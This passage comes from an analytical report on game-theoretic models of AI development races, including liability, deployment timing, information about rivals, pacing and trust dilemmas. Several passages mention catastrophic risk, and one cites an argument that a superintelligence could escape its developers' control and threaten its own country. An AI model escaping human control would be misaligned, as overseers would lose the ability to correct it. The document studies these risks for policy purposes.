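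The rule corrects the player's decision without making deployment profitable for it. With F = 400 and a prize of 500, the first player expects to lose 60 if it deploys and 100 if its rival deploys instead. Deployment is worth 40 to the two players together, because the liability is a payment to somebody else rather than an additional harm.

After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit it in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the formula, by contrast, the player pays only after a failure. If an uncertified deployment always costs the player its deposit, a deposit of 2(1 − p)D is enough, which is 200 in the example. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and considers the rule most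 useful for severe accidents that people survive. A smaller liability still raises the threshold, from 20 to 120 when F = 100.

### How exact does the symmetry have to be?

The catastrophe cancels out of a player's decision only if the player expects the same harm whether it deploys or holds back. This is true in Tan's main model because the rival would deploy at the same moment with the same chance of success. If deploying adds h to the player's expected harm, the threshold is (I + h)/p. The next table gives this threshold under several assumptions about what happens when the player holds back. The player's deployment still costs 10 and has an even chance of going well.

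| If the player holds back | Threshold, D = 200 | Threshold, D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys, with the same chance of success | 20 | 20 |
| The rival deploys with a probability of only 90 percent | 40 | 220 |
| The rival deploys, with a 60 percent chance of success | 60 | 420 |
| The rival deploys, and its failure costs the player a quarter less than the player's own failure would | 70 | 520 |
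| The rival deploys, with a 45 percent chance of success | 0 | below 0 |

Even a small departure from symmetry makes the catastrophe relevant to the decision again, and the departure matters more when the catastrophe is worse. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival also holds back, raising D from 200 to 2,000 raises the threshold from 40 to 220. A rival under less pressure might also spend longer on safety research, which raises the chance of success in Tan's model, and the third row would then apply.

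The fourth row fits accidents that people survive. A company whose own system fails may face lawsuits and lose customers, while its rival suffers only the general damage. That company already bears some of the private liability that Tan wants regulators to create. D cancels even if the two players have unequal losses, although Tan lists equal losses as a simplifying assumption. It cancels for any player that would lose the same amount from its own failure as from its rival's.

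In the last row, the player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. This gives it another reason to deploy, which Tan calls the saviour premium, and a worse catastrophe makes this reason stronger. With D = 2,000, the player would deploy even without a prize. If it is right, deploying first reduces the risk, here from 55 to 50 percent. But both players may believe they are the safer one, and at most one can be right. Tan finds this argument for deploying in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

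These differences affect Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI accident, would not slow the race. Tan argues that such an accident would only make players expect a larger D, which cancels out. That follows if each player is certain that its rival will deploy, but a larger D makes players more cautious if they have some doubt. An accident might also make them less confident that deployment will go well. If p fell from 1/2 to 1/4 for both players, the threshold would double from 20 to 40 even with perfect symmetry.

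### When customers and suppliers share the liability

Moving liability from one company to another doesn't always change how much they invest in safety. Tsoy's model, which covers only smaller failures, has one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency bears the cost, but Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for part of it. If the total liability doesn't change, safety investment and profits stay the same, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees.

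This works because the provider and each firm negotiate over the fee and, in this version, over the firm's safety spending. Rival AI developers have no such contract with each other or with the public. In Tsoy's model, adding liability does change investment, unlike dividing existing liability differently. It usually makes safety more valuable to the companies. But if much of the new cost comes from accidents that training can't prevent, it may mainly shrink the business and leave less reason to invest.

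Since a firm with lower accident costs takes sales from its rivals, its own gain from safety exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With ten firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is 4. If doubling the amount of safety data halves the preventable accident costs, each firm then aims for twice the level of safety that would maximise the industry's profits.

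That level isn't necessarily too high for society, because customers also benefit when firms have lower costs. Once that benefit is counted, firms overinvest only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is above 2. For γ = 0.5, that requires at least eight firms, and two firms never overinvest by this measure. The measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Including that harm often raises the best level of safety, but can also lower it, because people use a safer product more and so have more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

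More competition can also make products less safe. With γ = 0.5, raising the number of firms from two to ten lowers each firm's target safety level by a third, because each has less profit to protect. The level that would maximise industry profits falls by more than 60 percent. So firms can invest more in safety than would maximise industry profits and still invest less than they would with fewer competitors.

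The provider, by contrast, invests more when more firms use its model, and with enough firms total safety rises again. But if it has the same bargaining power as the firms and charges a flat subscription, it receives only half of what its safety training is worth to them, so it may train too little. As long as the firms also do some safety training, they make up for the shortfall. The final products are equally safe but cost more to make, because each firm repeats work the provider could have done once for all of them.

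### Deploying too early or too late

In the model by Choi and colleagues, developers choose when to deploy a system that may turn out to be unsafe, rather than how much to spend on safety. Waiting lets them test it first, and deploying reveals whether it is safe. If a system proves unsafe, its developer can withdraw it, which limits the harm to one period.

Choi and colleagues show that a single developer should bear less than the full harm if customers receive part of the benefit. If customers gain C for each unit of the developer's profit, the best liability is the total harm divided by 1 + C. Suppose customers gain as much as the developer, and an unsafe system does harm worth 100 times the developer's profit. With a liability of 50 times its profit, a developer with only one chance to deploy would do so if the risk were below about 2 percent, which is also the right limit for society.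 With full liability, it would refuse any risk above 1 percent. Tan's rule requires full liability because the players in that model receive the whole benefit.

With two developers, deployment can come too early or too late. A developer that deploys a safe system early keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows, so each has a reason to go first. But each also has a reason to wait, because the two systems may have the same flaws and the developer that waits can learn from what happens to its rival.

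The following table gives one developer's expected profit over two equally weighted periods, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas. A developer alone in the market earns 100 per period if its system is safe and loses 1,000 if it is unsafe. If both developers are in the market, they share these amounts. An early developer keeps 70 percent of the market when its rival joins later. The two systems are either both safe or both unsafe.

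| | 10% risk, perfect test | 15% risk, test finds 70% of unsafe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 45 | 4.3 |
| Deploys while the rival waits | 53 | −5.5 |
| Waits while the rival deploys | 27 | 25.5 |
| Both deploy early | 40 | 10 |

In the first case, each developer does better to deploy early whatever its rival does, so both do, and each earns 40 instead of the 45 it would earn if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between a careful and a fast developer. The price of anarchy is 1.13 if only the developers' profits count. If an early developer kept just 60 percent of the market, both waiting would also be an equilibrium. Each would then deploy early only if it expected the other to do so, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a fear of missing out.

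In the second case, each developer does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. Their tests miss many unsafe systems, so an early deployment would be valuable to both, but each would rather let the other take the risk. They earn 4.3 each instead of 10, and the price of anarchy is 2.4. This loss from too much caution is larger than the loss from haste in the first case.

The second result depends on how much harm falls on outsiders. If both developers deploy early, the expected value for society is positive only when the total harm from an unsafe system is less than about 11 times the value of a safe one to developers and customers together in one period. If the harm is greater, waiting is no longer a mistake. Choi and colleagues find more generally that when the two periods count equally and the harm is large enough, society does best if neither developer deploys early.

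Whether developers deploy too early or too late also depends on the risk. When Choi and colleagues set the liability equal to one period's profit and raise the probability that a system is unsafe, the main problem changes from premature deployment to excessive delay. At still higher probabilities, neither developer deploys early, which is also best for their joint profit. Premature deployment is more likely when the first developer has a stronger advantage. It is also more likely when the two systems are more similar, because there is then a greater chance that both are safe and compete for the same customers.

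## Does knowing more about rivals reduce the loss?

Information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what developers learn. Learning about a rival's capability affects how hard a developer competes for the prize, and learning about its safety spending affects how much safety the developer still wants to buy. The general bounds for players with private information rely on the smoothness condition, which races may not satisfy, so one has to work out the effect separately for each model.

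### Knowing how capable rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, teams don't even know their own capability. AI research was close to this when they wrote in 2013, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, each team knows every team's capability.

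With no information, two teams choose a safety level of μ/(2e), as before, where μ is the range of capabilities and e is enmity. With private information, a team of capability x chooses x/(1 + e). With public information, the choice depends on the leader's lead, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ to win. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is at most (1 − e)s, and the highest safety level at which this holds is

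s = Δ/e

In all three conditions, teams choose full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The formulas imply these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Range of capabilities μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
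| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. With e = 1 and μ = 1, letting each team learn its own capability raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent and the price of anarchy from 2 to 3. Weak teams become reckless because they rarely win and so have little to lose from lower safety. Strong teams use part of their advantage to be safer than weak teams, but this doesn't make up for the recklessness. It also brings the teams' scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety.

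Learning the rival's capability as well can raise or lower the risk. With private information, disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak, whereas with public information it is likely whenever the teams' capabilities are close. As the range of capabilities grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. For an enmity of e = 0.5, public information is safer than private information up to a range of about 1.67 and more dangerous above it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and the range are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need for an agreement.

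### Wide gaps and close races

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the logit function, so a state with a lower score can still win by luck. A state with capability xᵢ and safety level sᵢ has a performance of kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ, and it beats its rival j with probability

exp(mkᵢ) / (exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 55 percent chance of winning at m = 2, 62 percent at m = 5 and 73 percent at m = 10.

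Suppose two states know that they are equally capable. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, instead of ε/μ as in Armstrong's simplest case. The rest of the calculation is the same, so both states choose

s = 2/(em)

or full safety if this is above 1. The next table, worked out here from the same model, gives the risk of disaster when the states know the gap between them and enmity is 0.9.

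| Known gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

In a decisive race, learning that a rival is far behind or far ahead makes the race much safer, but learning that the rival is level makes it much more dangerous. In a race that depends mostly on luck, even level rivals have no reason to cut safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harmful effect outweighs the calming one only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. The differences are fairly small. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk with public information is 39 percent at m = 5 and 52 percent at m = 10, while their formula for private information gives about 40 and 47 percent. As m grows without limit,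 both risks approach 49 percent. Having no information is much safer, with a risk of 1 percent at m = 5 and 11 percent at m = 10.

But the formula for private information may overstate the risk. It calculates a state's chance of winning from capabilities alone, although more capable states also choose more safety and so give up part of their lead. At m = 5, it assumes that a state with the highest possible capability wins 90 percent of the time, but the safety levels it gives imply only 80 percent. An approximate numerical solution that corrects for this, also calculated for this report, gives a risk of about 31 percent instead of 40. That is below the 39 percent for public information, so public information may be more dangerous at m = 5 too.

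Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up and by 1961 had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In the model, a state that believes it is weak but cannot see its rival's capability takes large risks. But the United States learned of its mistake in 1961 and kept building, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the mistake can't explain most of the build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the 1957 launch of the satellite Sputnik as an example of a close race becoming public. The United States then prioritised its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

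So far, only the winner's safety has mattered. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the winner's safety level count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for 1 − γ. With no information, this multiplies the safety level that both states choose by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

With equal shares and e = 0.9, the factor is 0.55. At m = 10 and μ = 1.44, the risk rises from 11 to 51 percent. A state now gets less protection from its own precautions, and if it loses the race, those precautions mainly help a rival whose success it hardly values. In the simulations, the risk also rises with public information.

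In these models, states choose their level of safety only once. In a continuing race, states can respond to what they see, and Gan notes that hidden capabilities then make restraint harder to sustain.

### When a safety warning reveals progress

A developer can also reveal its capability by warning others about a danger. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but competitors also learned from it what Anthropic's model could do.

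*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that decides whether to publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning contains no direct information about the lab's progress, but advanced projects produce such evidence more often. In the paper's numerical example, 70 percent of labs with such evidence are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it believes the lab is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. If every lab published its evidence, the rival would always speed up.

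Advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up in response to a warning, so they publish warnings less often. In the example, 18 percent of them publish, compared with 28 percent of other labs. A published warning implies a 60 percent chance that the lab is advanced, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Overall, warnings lower the probability of an accident from 3.6 percent by 0.02 percentage points. If labs receive a larger reward for publishing, the rival always speeds up after a warning, and warnings instead raise the probability by 0.08 percentage points.

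A confidential channel to defenders works better in this example, even though it reaches fewer of them. If labs can choose between the two channels, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the accident probability falls by 0.16 points. Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if a lab's only benefit from publishing is a lower chance of a shared accident, because the lab would not otherwise accept the drawbacks of publishing.

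### Seeing what rivals spend on safety

In the baseline model with total effort and no prize, each developer fills only the gap that the others leave. Suppose there are two developers, and the second sees the first's spending before choosing its own. With L = 100, the first spends nothing because it knows that the second will then buy all 4.61 units. The division of spending doesn't affect the total cost, so the price of anarchy remains 1.05.

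Visible spending can reduce safety if the developers have different amounts to lose. Suppose developer A would lose 200 in a catastrophe and developer B would lose 100. If neither sees the other's spending, A buys 5.30 units of safety and the risk is 0.5 percent. If A moves first and B sees its choice, A can spend nothing and leave B to buy 4.61 units. The risk doubles to 1 percent, and the ratio of total cost to optimal cost rises from 1.01 to 1.13. When moving first, A would buy safety only if it had more than about 7.6 times as much to lose as B. Varian proved that when safety depends on two players' total effort, moving in sequence never leads to more safety than moving at the same time. Safety does not fall if the player with less to gain from it, relative to its cost, moves first.

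Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) tested this prediction in an experiment with pairs, reported in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*. In one version of the game, total contributions were lower when people moved in sequence, as predicted, but first movers left less of the burden to second movers than the theory implies. According to *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, a working-paper version of the study, some second movers punished low contributions by giving less than would have been best for themselves, which led first movers to give more.

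A prize makes moving first even more attractive. With V = 100 and κ = 0.36, the first developer leaves all the safety work to the second and is more likely to win. This is the unequal equilibrium described earlier, which costs the two developers slightly less in total than equal spending. The risk is 8.4 percent instead of 10 percent.

Under the weakest-link rule, letting the second developer see the first's spending helps much more. The second developer matches any spending up to ln L, so the first can safely spend that much. Varian showed that moving in sequence leaves only the best equilibrium. With L = 100, visible spending lowers the price of anarchy from 17.8 to 1 if there is no prize, and to 2.2 with the same prize as before.

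Under the best-shot rule, the first developer again leaves the work to the second. Visible spending still helps because the developers no longer have to guess who will do it. The table below gives the price of anarchy for two developers with L = 100 and no prize.

| How safety combines | Spending hidden | One developer moves first, visibly |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Weakest link | 17.8 | 1 |
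| Best shot, random choices allowed | 1.78 | 1.05 |

A rule that developers disclose their safety budgets would therefore do little for research that everyone can use, and might encourage some developers to rely on others. It could do much more for precautions that every lab has to take, such as securing its own models against theft. But the first developer's spending has to be hard to reverse, because a rival would have no reason to match spending that the first developer could quietly cut later.

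### The price of uncertainty

*The Price of Uncertainty in Security Games* (Grossklags, Johnson and Christin, 2009) measures how much a player loses by not knowing the risks that others face. Each of N computer users has a random probability of being attacked, anywhere between 0 and 1, and a successful attack costs L. As in the 2008 model by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, users can protect the shared network or insure themselves. One user is an expert who understands how each user's security depends on the others, and the rest are naive and ignore this.

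The price of uncertainty compares the expert's expected payoff when it knows everyone's probability of attack with its payoff when it knows only its own probability and the distribution of the others. One version of the measure is the largest difference between the two payoffs across all prices of protection and insurance. Another is the ratio of the two payoffs when each user starts with wealth L, where a ratio of 1 means uncertainty causes no loss.

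Under the best-shot rule, the difference is

2L(N − 1)^(N − 1) / (N + 1)^(N + 1)

This is 7.4 percent of L with two users and 0.3 percent with ten. An expert who doesn't know the others' risks never protects the network when protection is cheaper than insurance, and with many users somebody else probably will protect it. The payoff ratio is 1.09 with two users and falls towards 1 as the number of users grows.

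Under the weakest-link rule, the difference stays a roughly constant share of L as the network grows, because one unprotected user can make the expert's own protection useless. The payoff ratio is highest with four users but stays below 1.2. Under total effort, both measures fall quickly as users join. Across the three rules, the difference never exceeds 20 percent of L.

Grossklags and colleagues also test a ratio of costs, with initial wealth set to zero, and advise against using it. With two users under the best-shot rule and protection costing 1 percent of L, full information divides the expert's expected cost by 50 but saves the expert only half a percent of L. Like the price of anarchy, this ratio can look alarming even when the amounts involved are tiny.

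In this model, more information can't hurt the expert, because the naive users don't react to what the expert knows. *Are Security Experts Useful?* (Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, 2010) models several experts who respond to one another. Each user now has a random expected loss between 0 and 1, and the experts know either everyone's loss or only their own. Under the best-shot rule, with six users and a protection cost of 0.5, the network is safe 98 percent of the time if the experts know everyone's losses. If they know only their own, this falls to 88 percent with three experts and 50 percent with six, because each expects somebody else to pay for protection.

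Under the weakest-link rule, not knowing one another's losses makes experts doubt that everyone else will protect the network. With six experts and a protection cost of 0.1, all of them protect it 53 percent of the time if they know the losses, and never if they don't. Under total effort, this information changes nothing, because in this model the benefit of one user's protection doesn't depend on what the others do. Unlike the states in an AI race, these users have no prize to win, so learning about the others never gives them a reason to cut safety to get ahead.

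## Can repeated interaction keep developers at a safe pace?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to ask what makes coordination hard. Developers who choose only once cannot make their caution depend on what a rival does. If they can see and respond to each other's choices, an agreement may hold without outside enforcement.

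Suppose the two developers in the original prisoner's dilemma play it again every year, and each gives next year's costs a weight of δ relative to this year's. Both follow a grim trigger, which means working carefully until the other works fast, and then working fast forever. A developer that breaks the pattern loses 3 instead of 4 in that year, but 10 instead of 4 in every later year. Staying careful is better as long as

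1 ≤ 6δ/(1 − δ)

which is true for any δ of at least 1/7. Working fast every year is still an equilibrium too. The price of stability therefore falls from 2.5 to 1, while the price of anarchy stays at 2.5. Repetition adds good equilibria without removing the bad one.

### A race that somebody can win

The grim trigger fails if both developers know which year is the last. They will work fast in that year whatever happened before, so the threat can't deter them from working fast the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both work fast from the start.

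In an AI race nobody knows the last year, but any year could be the last. Abraham and colleagues model this for two countries. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either has accelerated. A country that keeps to the slower baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If the countries choose only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma when

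(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt when c is larger. With A − B = 100, x = 0.2 and c = 10, accelerating alone gains 30 and costs 10, so restraint fails.

Now suppose the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and use a grim trigger. Leaving aside any income before AGI, a country that accelerates first still loses 10, because both countries will accelerate from then on. It gains the 30 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. So in this example, restraint holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below a third. The same two countries could cooperate while AGI is distant and stop as it gets close. Abraham and colleagues add that cooperation is easier if gradual progress brings in more income when both countries hold back.

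Retaliation is even less effective in the model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two teams compete for a prize that takes W rounds of safe work to reach. An unsafe team works s times as fast and avoids the cost of safety, but loses everything with probability p. Some teams always work safely, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Teams tend to adopt the strategies of those that earn more per round.

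If the prize is much larger than the income along the way, two safe teams each earn half of it over W rounds. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast, so each earns s(1 − p) times as much per round. Safety is therefore better for the group when

p > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe behavior prevails only if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Measured in prizes per W rounds, this requires 1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

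p > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where teams would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe behavior spreads. The ratio of safe to unsafe earnings, 1/(s(1 − p)), rises from 1 at the bottom of the zone to 3 at the top, whatever the value of s.

Teams that copy their rival's last move don't shift these thresholds. By the time such a team responds, the unsafe team is one round ahead, and from then on both move at the same speed. With more than two teams the dilemma zone grows, since a single unsafe team is enough to win the prize.

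The lower threshold exists only because earnings in the model are measured per round, which makes finishing sooner a benefit in itself. If only total earnings mattered, safety would be better for the group at any positive p.

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe behavior usually prevails. This can happen even when the teams would earn more by taking risks. For example, with a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, a setback risk of 20 percent and a 50 percent chance of being caught each round, safe teams earn 1 each and unsafe teams earn 1.2, but safe behavior still prevails. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, but their measure of welfare leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

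### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each adjust their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate that either stays constant or rises with the distance from the threshold. Existing systems above the threshold remain dangerous even during a pause.

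A firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

where α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait. These strategies depend only on the firms' current positions, so neither firm has to punish the other for past actions.

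Which strategy can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard h. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the true risk, which may rise.

- Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not if h < (1 − g)(α − β).
- Both racing and pacing are equilibria if (1 − g)(α − β) ≤ h ≤ (1 − g)α.
- Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not if h > (1 − g)α.

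When both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and avoids the hazard h, so pacing together is worthwhile if h exceeds the lost growth. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. The middle region, where h lies between these two losses, exists because a rival's progress is harmful, and its width is (1 − g)β.

The next table gives an example calculated for this report, with r = 10 percent a year, α = 8 percent, β = 4 percent and g = 1/2. The values are multiples of a firm's current annual profit, and they assume that the firms start level with each other at the threshold and face a constant hazard above it.

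| Effective hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Pacing divided by racing | Chance of disaster within 20 years of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | 0.88 | 18% | Racing |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | 1.13 | 45% | Both |
| 4% | 10.0 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 55% | Both |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | 1.50 | 70% | Pacing |

At a hazard of 1 percent, the firms have no coordination problem. Both prefer racing to pacing, and an agreement between them wouldn't change that, although the public may disagree about an 18 percent chance of disaster. At 3 percent both would rather pace, but they can get stuck in a race. In the middle region, pacing divided by racing is a lower limit for the price of anarchy, and it reaches at most

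1 + (1 − g)β/(r − g(α − β))

If r is above α, this ratio is always less than 2 − g. The ratio is modest because firms stop racing once they would lose much more by racing. It is a poor guide to the loss to everyone else, since a race in which the firms lose 11 percent of their value can carry a 45 percent chance of disaster within 20 years.

One firm cannot escape the bad equilibrium by setting an example. In an illustration by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader gains a short safe period but loses its lead, and slowing down reduces its payoff from 0.345 to 0.340 per unit of initial profit.

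Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favor pacing. But even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of risk. Pacing also has to start in time. In the example above, at a hazard of 3 percent, level firms already past the threshold pause only if safety research will catch up within about 2.6 years.

### How bad can any equilibrium be?

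Firms could also respond to the whole history of the race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore study all subgame-perfect equilibria, which allow any such response except threats a firm would not carry out. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. When risk is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with the firms level on the threshold is a permanent race.

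They also limit how likely a disaster can be in any of these equilibria. The argument starts from the fact that a firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, because its rival cannot go faster and a slower rival only raises the firm's profits.

By pausing, a firm can guarantee itself a higher payoff than it could by racing. When one firm pauses on the threshold, the other can advance slowly and safely towards a later point where both are level on the threshold again, and from there it can count on at least the racing payoff. The other firm has good reason to advance safely because a disaster would end its own profits too, and its caution also protects the firm that paused. With the roles reversed, the pausing firm's higher guarantee makes a pause at an earlier point even more valuable. Repeating this step leads to a payoff V that each firm receives in every subgame-perfect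 equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh then calculate the highest average profits the firms could earn if they had accumulated a given amount of hazard by date t. If those profits are below V, no equilibrium can involve that much risk. Writing Λ(t) for the largest accumulated hazard that passes this test, the probability of a disaster by date t is at most

1 − exp(−Λ(t))

The result holds only if r is above α, g is above one half and the firms start tied at the threshold. It weakens for distant dates, because firms that discount the future give little weight to late risks.

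No equilibrium can give a firm less than the guarantee V, so V also sets an upper limit on the price of anarchy. V plays the same role as the participation bound in an ordinary contest, because a rival that wants to survive gives a pausing firm some protection.

### When rivals see each other late

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability, and it generates profits and risk, only once it is deployed. A firm can therefore race in secret for a period L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races forever.

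If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, developers cannot sustain pacing at any lag, however short. If it is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing at any lag. Between these two values, pacing is possible only up to a maximum lag, provided the hazard itself always stays below (1 − g)α. In the example with r = 10 percent, the maximum lag is about 8 months at a hazard of 2.1 percent, 3.5 years at 2.5 percent and 8 years at 3 percent. These figures depend on how fast profits change, and if all the rates were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at any lag.

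Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research from inside the firm.

The effect of transparency is less simple in *Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper. In its model, firms advance at full speed until they stop for good, and only further development creates risk. If firms see each other's choices immediately, the race always ends by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too, but that point can be far too late. In one of the paper's examples, the firms' joint profits would be highest if they stopped when the accumulated risk of disaster was 22 percent, but in the equilibria they stop somewhere between 44 and 78 percent. By this report's own calculation, with a discount rate of 10 percent, the price of anarchy is at least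 1.45 and the price of stability at least 1.05.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm notices its rival's stop only after a random delay, and that each firm fears its rival may be a type that never stops. Shorter delays make it safer to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow. But a firm also loses less by continuing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

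In the paper's numerical example, the hazard is very high and each firm believes there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If the time unit is a year, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. When the average delay is between 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below 7 months. At this level of distrust, a moderate improvement in monitoring would therefore make things worse, while a large one would make them better.

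### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Supporters of a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) often argue that restraint cannot last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one version of this argument, which holds that the winner takes everything, the loser cannot retaliate by building its own system, and a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

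Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two premises of the case for racing but argue that they count against it. The premises are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. A system that could defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its own country if it escaped control. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge could overpower their own democracy. Each state would therefore rather hold back if its rival did. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

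In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (These payoffs follow their text. Their table, if read row first, swaps the last two, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.) Under the text's payoffs, holding back is better if a state thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than 1 in 9. They therefore argue that verification can be far from perfect.

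Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. The United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 percent, and the chance that China will build one if it doesn't at 20 percent. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. With these numbers, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure of China's restraint. The results differ because of how bad it is to be the only one that holds back. A decisive military advantage, which makes a race dangerous, also makes that outcome terrible and so raises the trust needed to avoid a race.

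Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate where the line between the two games lies. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, and does so more when the technological uncertainty σ is low. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

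| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Mutual pause is an equilibrium if C is at least | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

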